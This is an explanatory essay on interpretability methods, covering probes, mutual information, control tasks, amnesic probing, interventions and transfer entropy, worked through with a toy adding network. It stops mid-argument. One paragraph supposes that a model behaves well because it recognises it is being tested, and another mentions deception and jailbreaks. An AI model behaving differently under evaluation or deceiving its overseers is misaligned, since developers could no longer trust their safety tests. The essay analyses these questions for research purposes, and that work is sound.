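# When statistical dependence inside a model licenses claims about what the model uses

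## What is the difference between containing information and using it?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, so engineers don't choose them individually. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A standard technique is to run a trained network on many inputs, record the numbers in its middle layers, and check whether they reveal some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a film review is favourable. They often do, which means the network contains information about the property that an outside observer could recover. This doesn't show that the network uses the information to produce its output, but researchers have often concluded that it does after finding the information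 there.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A network adds three whole numbers i, j and k, each between 0 and 9, using three hidden units. The first computes i + j, the second computes i + j + k, and the third copies k. The output layer then takes a weighted sum of these three values, with weights 0, 1 and 0.

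For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the hidden units take the values 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 0 × 3 + 1 × 6 + 0 × 3 = 6. For inputs 4, 5 and 6, the hidden units take the values 9, 15 and 6, and the output is 15. The output depends only on the second hidden unit, because the other two have output weights of zero. But the first unit equals i + j on all 1,000 possible inputs, and the third equals k, so someone who looked only at the hidden values could conclude that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the third and then combines them.

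But the story is false. Suppose we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite the first unit with 9, the value it had for 4, 5 and 6. If the network added the first unit to the third, the output would be 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6. It would stay at 6 even if we overwrote the unit with a million, because the output layer multiplies that unit by zero. If we overwrite the second unit with 15, the output changes to 15.

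Geiger and colleagues' example proves that information can be perfectly readable from a unit that has no influence on the output. They picked the weights by hand, so the example doesn't show how common such units are in trained networks.

### Activations, features and probes

The language models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are much larger networks of the same general kind. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. The list for a given layer, position and input is called an activation. In the toy network, the hidden activation for 1, 2 and 3 is (3, 6, 3). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer of a transformer, the design that most of these models share, adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. What an early layer writes there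 can stay available to later layers, whether or not any of them reads it.

Single numbers in an activation seldom correspond to single concepts, so researchers look at directions instead. Reading a direction means multiplying each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adding the products. In the toy network, reading the direction (1, 0, 0) gives i + j. A feature is a direction, or a subspace made of several directions, that researchers take to represent some property. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as simply a subspace and leave its meaning for experiments to determine. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to its concept. Requiring this would assume what an experiment has yet to show, so the purely geometric definition is safer here.

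A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the network as a function f of an input x, its activation at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as a second function g that maps f_l(x) to a guess about the property z. The researcher trains g on labelled examples and scores it on fresh ones. If probes of a given kind do well, the property is decodable by probes of that kind. Belinkov points out that the original task plays no part in this procedure, because neither the training nor the scoring of g uses what f outputs.

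The phrase "of some stated kind" matters because a failed probe shows only that the property is not there in a form the probe can handle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the eye as an example. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the brain works it out from them, but not yet in a form that a linear probe (one that takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold) could read.

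### Information in bits

Information theory puts amounts on all this. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable when somebody learns another:

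I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin after it lands and reports the result correctly nine times in ten, whichever way it fell. The report reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to 0.47, so it carries 0.53 bits about the coin. The measure is symmetric, so the coin also carries 0.53 bits about the report, and we can't tell from the number which produced the other.

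Conditional mutual information asks the same question when a third variable is already known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

If two friends each write down the result of the same fair coin toss without error, their notes share 1 bit of mutual information. Once the toss is known, one note adds nothing about the other, so their conditional mutual information is 0. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If someone tosses two fair coins independently and records whether they match, the record and the first coin share no information. Once the second coin is known, the record determines the first, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

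In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) starts from mutual information as the natural measure of whether an activation bears information about a property. A successful probe guarantees that this mutual information is at least a certain amount.

If all 1,000 inputs to the toy network are equally likely, the first unit carries 4.03 bits about i + j, which is all the information there is about that sum. It also shares 1.03 bits with the output, although it doesn't affect the output. The third unit carries all 3.32 bits of k, but it doesn't affect the output either. The second unit, the only one that does, carries just 0.32 bits about k, because a total of 13, for instance, is compatible with every value k can take. Anyone who picked the unit with the most information about k would therefore choose the third unit instead of the one through which k affects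 the output.

Conditional mutual information cannot distinguish the working unit from the idle ones when each side can be computed from the other. Once the second unit is known, the first unit, which is idle, adds 0 bits about the output. But once the first and third units are known, the second unit also adds 0 bits, even though it is the working unit, because the other two always sum to the total.

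### Observing a value and setting it

The difference is in the wiring, which a causal graph shows. The graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In the toy network, arrows run from i and j to the first unit, from all three inputs to the second, and from k to the third. Only the second unit has an arrow to the output. The first unit and the output are statistically dependent because i and j affect both. Common causes like these are called confounders, and the toss was one for the two friends' notes.

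The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference this makes. Conditioning on X = x means picking out the cases in which X happened to have the value x. The operation do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside and letting everything else run as before. Take the first hidden unit and the value 18. Among the 1,000 inputs, the unit reaches 18 only when i and j are both 9, and in those cases the output averages 22.5. Now set the unit to 18 on every input. The output averages 13.5, exactly as it did without the change. In symbols, with U for the first unit and Y for the output:

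E[Y | U = 18] = 22.5, while E[Y | do(U = 18)] = 13.5

A probe, however good, works entirely with quantities of the conditioning kind.

### Four claims that sound alike

The claim that a model "encodes" or "represents" a property can mean at least four things, listed here from easiest to hardest to establish.

1. The property is decodable from the activation.
2. The activation predicts the behaviour.
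3. Changing the activation changes the behaviour.
4. The network uses the activation because it carries that property.

A property can be decodable from an activation that predicts nothing about behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it. There are similar cases in language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

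A direction can also predict the output perfectly without influencing it. In the toy network, the sum of the first and third units, which is the reading along the direction (1, 0, 1), always equals the output, but changing the activation along that direction does not change the output.

The list orders claims by how much evidence they need, but a claim further down does not always imply the earlier ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's count, though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping activations had no effect.

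Interventions come closer to the everyday meaning of use, but only some changes to an activation show it. A network uses a feature for a behaviour if changing the feature, within its normal range, changes the behaviour through the network's own later computation. The change must stay within the normal range because a large enough change to almost any part of the network that connects to the output will affect the behaviour. The effect must come through later computation so that it reflects what the network does with the feature, not an answer the experimenter inserted along with it.

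Even an intervention that meets both conditions does not show that the output changed because of the property being tested. In the toy network, a linear probe decodes the property "the total is 14 or more" from the second unit without error. The unit predicts the output, and changing it from 6 to 15 changes both the property and the output. These results do not show that the network uses the information that the total is large, because changing the unit from 6 to 8 also changes the output while leaving the total below 14. The network responds to the exact total, which determines whether the total is 14 or more.

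In a real model, the same activation carries information about many properties at once, and Harding shows how this can mislead an experimenter. A language model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [gap] at us" and correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". A researcher suspects that it relies on whether each noun is singular or plural. She removes that information from the activation, and the model no longer ranks "waves" higher. Unknown to her, the edit has also scrambled the activation's information about grammatical structure, which alone could account for the result. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that lowers the information about the property for every plausible probe and leaves what probes read about all other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information. Harding concedes that the second requirement is demanding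 and that experiments will only approximate it.

Biology has the same problem with cruder tools. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing, while permanently destroying it caused only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect was real but was poor evidence about what the region contributes to song. Baker and colleagues discuss an older case, a region of the frog's brain that responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey. Few doubt that the region matters to the behaviour, but researchers still argue over whether its activity stands for "frog food" or "small moving object". If a stroke there impaired the snapping, that would show that the region influences the behaviour, but not what its activity stands for. Stimulating just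 the right neurons, so that the frog snapped at a worm that was not there, would be better evidence about content.

That last case suggests a better test than damage, which is to induce a specific mistake and see whether the behaviour goes wrong in the way we would predict from the content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example with two shapes and two faces, where the solver must say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) matches the relation between the faces. One internal variable is 1 if the faces have the same expression. If the solver is shown two smiling faces but the variable is forced to 0, it answers as it would if the expressions differed. The variable misrepresents the faces, and the output is wrong in the corresponding way. Harding adds a test that involves correcting a mistake. If a model wrongly rejects the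 sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and the proposed explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb, then moving the activation towards "noun" without changing anything else should improve the model's judgement of the sentence.

These tests cannot rule out every rival property that might explain the effect, because there is no complete list of them. A researcher can, however, name the likely rivals and show that the effect follows the proposed property in cases where it and a rival differ. The strength of a claim that a network uses an activation because it carries some property therefore depends on which rivals researchers have tested.

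### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply this scheme to refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. Let h be the model's internal state at some layer and y its response.

Association means that h and refusal are statistically dependent, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). A researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and finds that she can use h to tell them apart. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. A concept from an earlier layer may influence both h and the decision to refuse. For example, if the model refused every prompt that mentioned weapons, a layer that only encoded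 the topic would predict refusal very well.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the rate changes, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Other routes to the same behaviour may exist, so the result does not establish that the layer is the refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues similarly note that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model encodes refusal. The result also does not show that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

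The counterfactual level concerns a single case. Suppose a prompt x₀ jailbroke the model, with internal state h₀ and a harmful response y₀. The counterfactual question is which change to h₀ would have made the model refuse x₀. Without a fuller causal model, the answer supports a claim only about that run.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most experiments on activations stay at the level of intervention, however they are described, because a counterfactual needs an account of which background factors remain fixed. This seems too strict for the raw numbers inside a network. Geiger and colleagues note that a neural network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and manipulate everything. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the random seed can rerun the exact case with one activation altered, so there are no hidden background factors to infer. But a counterfactual question about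 a concept, such as "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", has no definite answer until somebody establishes which change to h₀ counts as recognising harm.

Because of the same gap, Pearl's levels do not correspond exactly to the four claims. Decodability and prediction concern association, and the effect of changing an activation concerns intervention. Showing that a network uses an activation because of what it carries also requires interventions, but they must separate the property from alternatives, and the claim also needs an argument about what the activation stands for. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They acknowledge that verbs such as "encodes" may be habits of the field rather than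 deliberate causal claims.

The choice of reading matters for a claim such as "the model represents that it is being tested", because developers rely on tests to judge whether a model is safe to release. If the claim means only that a probe can tell test prompts from ordinary ones, the probe may just be detecting the stilted style in which people write tests, and the claim gives no reason to doubt the results. If it means that the model behaves well because it has the information that it is being tested, good results are little evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Deleting the supposed feature and seeing no change in behaviour could mean that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or that it never used the deleted feature, as with the first unit in the adding network. The same distinction applies to claims about deception. A lie detector can rely on information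 the model never uses, as long as the correlation holds, but deleting that information would not make the model honest.

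## What do probes and mutual information show?

A probe's errors put a lower limit on how much information an activation carries about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derive this limit for grammatical labels in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, but the argument works for any property people can label.

Write A for the activation and Z for the property. For each activation a, the probe outputs a probability q(z | a) for every possible label z. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(z | a) over the correct labels. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 pays 1 bit for that example, and one that gives it 1/8 pays 3 bits. If p(z | a) is the true probability of each label given the activation, the average cost splits into two parts:

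cross-entropy = H(Z | A) + average KL(p ‖ q)

H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect probe. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Z | A). Putting this into the definition of mutual information gives the bound:

I(A; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | A) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

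Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, for part of speech. In their English text, a word's part of speech (one of 16 categories, such as noun or verb) has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on text it hadn't been trained on, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 of those 3.61 bits, or 94%. The test text has to be new because a large enough probe can memorise the labels of its training examples, whatever the activations contain.

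The bound is only a lower bound. For Marathi, it guarantees 2.41 of 3.17 bits, and the shortfall may be due to the probe's small training set of 2,997 words. Subtracting one lower bound from another also doesn't give a bound on the difference. In Turkish, the probe's cross-entropy was 0.36 bits on BERT's activations but 0.23 on fastText vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. If BERT's activation identifies the word, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, it can be used to look up the fastText vector, so it has at least as much information about Turkish grammar as that vector, and the gap in cross-entropy comes from the probes. Comparisons between two layers of one network can go wrong in the same way.

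### Why the true amount says little

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound on mutual information. But we would learn almost nothing about the network from a perfect probe's result.

By the data-processing inequality, if a network computes an activation f(X) from an input X, then I(f(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z). Anything someone could work out about Z from f(X), they could also work out from X by computing f(X) first. If f is invertible, so that no two inputs give the same activation, X can also be recovered from f(X), and the two quantities are equal.

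The adding network's hidden activation determines i + j and k but not i and j separately, so it keeps only about 7.35 of the 9.97 bits in the input. A language model's activations can hold much more information. Pimentel and colleagues point out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two sentences gave exactly the same activation. They assume this never happens and ignore the rounding that real computers do. Under these assumptions, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentences do.

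The argument applies equally to any layer of BERT, or to a network with random weights, as long as different inputs give different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well text predicts grammar, which is a fact about the language. When researchers report that a property "emerges" in the middle layers, its mutual information with the activation can't have risen there, but the information may have become easier to extract.

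### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted message may contain everything about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it. To someone who can't break the code, it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed prediction rules, each of which turns an activation into probabilities for the labels:

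H_V(Z | A) = the lowest cross-entropy that any rule in V achieves

I_V(A → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | A)

H_V(Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Z without using the activation. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, V-information measures how much information about Z a linear probe can extract from the activation.

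The first hidden unit in the adding network holds i + j, so it has the full 1 bit of information about whether i + j is even. But a linear probe on this unit can only apply a cut-off, and odd and even values alternate from 0 to 18, so the best cut-off is right 55% of the time. A logistic probe, the usual linear kind that outputs probabilities, does no better in bits than if it ignored the unit, so the V-information is 0. If a later layer computed the remainder after dividing i + j by 2, a linear probe could read the whole bit from it. The V-information would then be 1 bit, although the mutual information would be 1 bit in both places.

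V-information can therefore grow as a network processes its input, so it is a meaningful way to compare layers, or a trained network with an untrained one. It is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for activations with thousands of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error for V-information when the rules in V are simple enough.

But the researcher chooses V, and the network's later layers may extract more or less information than the rules in V can. Information that is usable for one purpose may also be useless for another. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found that fifteen measurements of a small network helped predict how it would respond to a disturbance in training, but didn't reliably help find another network that would respond similarly.

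### Control tasks and description length

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the task from its own training labels. To check for this, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. These labels follow no pattern, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

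They tested the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

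Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a probe should not be penalised for it. Information about the random labels can also come from the activations, not only from the probe. An activation that identifies a word contains full information about any label that depends on the word, including a random one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. Control tasks are better understood as testing how easily a probe can extract one set of labels compared with another.

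Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this ease directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens her message because it gives the correct labels high probability, and a label with probability q takes only −log₂ q bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also has to get it to him somehow.

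In one version, Alice sends a small first batch of labels uncompressed, and she and the receiver train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. If the pattern is simple, the probe becomes accurate early and most of the labels take few bits. In the other version, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and a more complicated probe takes more bits. In both versions, the total number of bits, called the description length, reflects both the probe's errors and the effort of finding it.

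Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real parts of speech and 91.9% for random ones, a difference that is easy to overlook, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. On the layer below, which gives each word a fixed vector, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels still had the longer description length, at 267 kilobits against 163. These figures come from the version in which Alice sends the weights, and the other version gave similar results.

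Researchers still use control tasks, and the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's capacity. The best recent controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The average margin in AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure) was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

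Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, work out when a margin of this kind reflects something the model has learned. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it only the start and end positions, and probed for the positions in between. As a control, they used a second probe to try to recover the positions that would result under a different set of rules for what the instructions mean. They prove that a positive margin is due at least partly to the model's training if the control rules are easier to probe for than the original ones, both when the model was trained on the rules being probed and when it was trained on the other set.

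### Untrained networks as a baseline

Probing the same network with random weights is another way to find out what training contributed. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Probes still identified the part of speech 95.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The description length was 483 kilobits for the word vectors alone, 273 with random layers on top and 209 with trained layers. Randomly mixing neighbouring words therefore produced about three-quarters of the reduction that the trained layers did.

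Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that "predicted" emotional scenes, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods have a similar weakness, since they often find plausible explanations in networks that have learned nothing. Their test runs the same probe on B copies of the network with random weights and computes

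p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Probes on BERT predicted whether a film review was favourable much better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on the final layers of a small language model predicted the locations of named places better than the random baseline did.

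The film-review result is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21 (about 0.048), so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. The probes also had only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, though it never reached significance. The test measures whether training made the property easier to decode, not whether the network uses it. Training could make information easier to decode without the network ever using it, and the network could rely on information that random weights also preserve.

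### Training where the property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether a network would carry information about a property that didn't help with its training task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs can't improve its answers by using tense, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using new sentences in the past and the present.

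The probes did about equally well after both kinds of training. For one type of recurrent network, an older design for processing text, their accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar when the grammatical number of the subject was held constant in training (78.8%, against 79.5% after ordinary training) and when that of the object was (75.5% against 76.1%).

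Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% under ordinary training. It was still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. In an artificial version of the task, the network only had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer, and a probe could still identify those strings well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

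The experiment shows that we can't tell from probe accuracy whether a property was useful in training. It comes close to showing that the networks didn't use tense, but doesn't prove it. The past-tense sentences were selected using automatic labels that agreed with the original labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. Another test suppressed a property and measured how well a network still did its task, but the method didn't remove the property completely. Training on past-tense pairs also doesn't teach a network either to rely on tense or to ignore it when given a present-tense sentence.

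Recent models also encode far more information than a given answer requires. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the best layer detected properties of the other objects, which the question didn't mention, with 56% to 87% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for the same properties on the two final scores that decide between "yes" and "no" were exactly 50% accurate. This is what we would expect if the other objects didn't affect the answer, but Fedzechkina and colleagues didn't alter the models' activations, so these results show only what information was present. Keeping such details can also be useful in a general-purpose model, because the next question may be about them.

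### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, probed for the property and then removed it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

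BERT's word accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 738 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 585 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 264 |
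| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 133 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 36 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 22 |

Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, yet removing information about them reduced BERT's word prediction accuracy the most. Probes found phrase boundaries quite well, but removing information about those didn't harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.085 between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.871). They concluded that probe accuracy doesn't indicate how much a property matters to the task.

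Six properties are too few to establish that there is no relationship. The effects are also hard to compare, because the method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions for grammatical relations but only 22 for the ends of phrases. Deleting 738 random directions does almost as much damage. Subtracting the damage from random deletion for each property raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still far from significant with six properties. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of decodability here, since always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities but only 11% for grammatical relations.

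The result for phrase boundaries is more informative, because one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property need not matter to the output. But it holds only for tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.3%. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. All of these comparisons depend on the deletion removing the intended property and little else.

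Other evidence on whether decodability tracks use is mixed. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that properties with shorter description lengths were more likely to guide a model's predictions. He also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found that the layers where probes did best were not the ones that mattered most in further training on the same task. Ease of extraction may therefore be a reasonable guide to which properties are worth testing, but testing whether the model uses them requires an intervention.

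### When a probe fails

Even if decodability doesn't establish use, failure to decode a property might rule out its use. Elazar and colleagues assume this when they write that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. Some early probing papers similarly took a failed probe to mean that the network didn't represent the property.

The inference would hold if the mutual information between the activation and the property were known to be zero, because an activation that is independent of a property can't carry information about it to later layers. But a probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information, and a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount. The logistic probe extracted nothing about whether i + j is even, although the unit's activation fully determined the answer. If later layers computed the remainder after dividing i + j by 2 and based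 the output on it, the network would be using information that the probe failed to extract.

Researchers can check whether a linear probe missed information by trying a stronger probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this after linear probes scored only .560 and .572 in two layers of a small transformer. Probes with a hidden layer scored .525 and .517, so the weak result wasn't due to using linear probes. This makes it less likely that the layers held the information in another form, but no finite set of probes can rule out every form. A stronger probe also usually needs more labelled data.

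A probe can also miss a property because it reads too little of the network. Suppose the property is whether the total i + j + k is even. The first hidden unit, which holds i + j, has 0 bits of information about this, because k is as likely to be odd as even. The third unit, which holds k, also has 0 bits. Together they determine the answer, as the two coins did in the matching example. No probe of either unit alone could find the property, however powerful the probe was and however much data it had. The same can happen when the parts are attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between tokens), layers or token positions. A property may also be stored entirely at a token position the probe doesn't read, and an attention head can move it from there when a later layer uses it.

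A probe's failure to find a property is therefore most informative when the probe reads everything that the relevant part of the network reads and is at least as powerful as that part. A linear probe on the whole activation just before a purely linear output layer comes close to meeting this condition. If a linear probe fails on one token's activation in the middle of a large model, with dozens of nonlinear layers still to come, the failure shows only that linear probes can't easily find the property there.

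## How does transfer entropy fail?

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two variables affects the other. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is meant to show this by using recordings made over time, since causes come before their effects. Neuroscientists and others now use it to infer which parts of a system influence which. Researchers compute it from recordings alone, without altering the system, so it would be a convenient way to trace influence through a neural network if it were reliable. But simple examples using coin tosses show that it can be zero when one variable's influence on another is total, and positive when there is no influence.

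### Adding time to mutual information

Let X and Y be two series with one value each per time step. The simplest way to use time order is to compute the mutual information between X's last value and Y's next one. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that this mixes information that passes from X to Y with information the two share because of a common history or input. If both series switch between 0 and 1 in step, X's last value predicts Y's next value perfectly, but so does Y's own last value. Schreiber therefore asked how much the past of X adds once we know the past of Y:

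T(X → Y) = I(Y_t; past of X | past of Y)

Suppose X is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step, and Y copies X one step later. X's past determines Y's next value, and Y's own past doesn't help predict it, so T(X → Y) is 1 bit. T(Y → X) is 0 because neither series' past helps predict the next toss. Transfer entropy therefore gives the correct direction of influence in this case.

Schreiber also simulated a lattice of 100 sites in which influence could travel only one way. Transfer entropy against that direction stayed at about zero at every coupling strength, while delayed mutual information was positive in both directions at some strengths. In recordings of a sleeping patient with a breathing disorder, transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing rate than the other way. Schreiber added that both rates could be responding to an outside trigger.

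Transfer entropy extends an older idea from the economist Clive Granger, who proposed that X causes Y if the past of X improves a prediction of Y that already uses all other available information. "Causality" in this sense means better prediction. Granger causality originally compared two linear regressions, one with X and one without, while transfer entropy covers relationships of any form. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that the two measures agree up to a factor of 2 when the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution. In that case, if leaving X out raises the variance of the prediction error by a proportion F, the transfer entropy is ½ log₂(1 + F) bits, so doubling the error variance corresponds to half a bit.

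### Two series that copy each other

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, discuss a counterexample by Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani in which each series copies the other:

X_t = Y_{t−1} and Y_t = X_{t−1}

Suppose two series, X and Y, each copy the other's previous value at every step, and two independent coin tosses set their starting values. If X starts at 1 and Y at 0, X runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and Y runs 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing X at any step would change Y at the next. But Y_t = X_{t−1} = Y_{t−2}, so Y's own past already predicts its next value perfectly, and X's past adds no information. The same holds with X and Y swapped, so transfer entropy is 0 in both directions.

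Similarly, in Schreiber's simulations, the lattice settled into a pattern that alternated in time and space at a coupling strength of about 0.18. Mutual information between neighbouring sites was 1 bit and transfer entropy was 0. Schreiber counted this result as a success because the sites were no longer producing or exchanging information. But they were still coupled, so changing one site would have changed its neighbour.

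Using less history appears to solve the problem. If we condition only on Y_{t−1}, which says nothing about Y_t because the two starting tosses were independent, X_{t−1} supplies the whole answer and transfer entropy is 1 bit. But now suppose that Y ignores X and simply repeats its own value from two steps earlier, while X still copies Y:

X_t = Y_{t−1} and Y_t = Y_{t−2}

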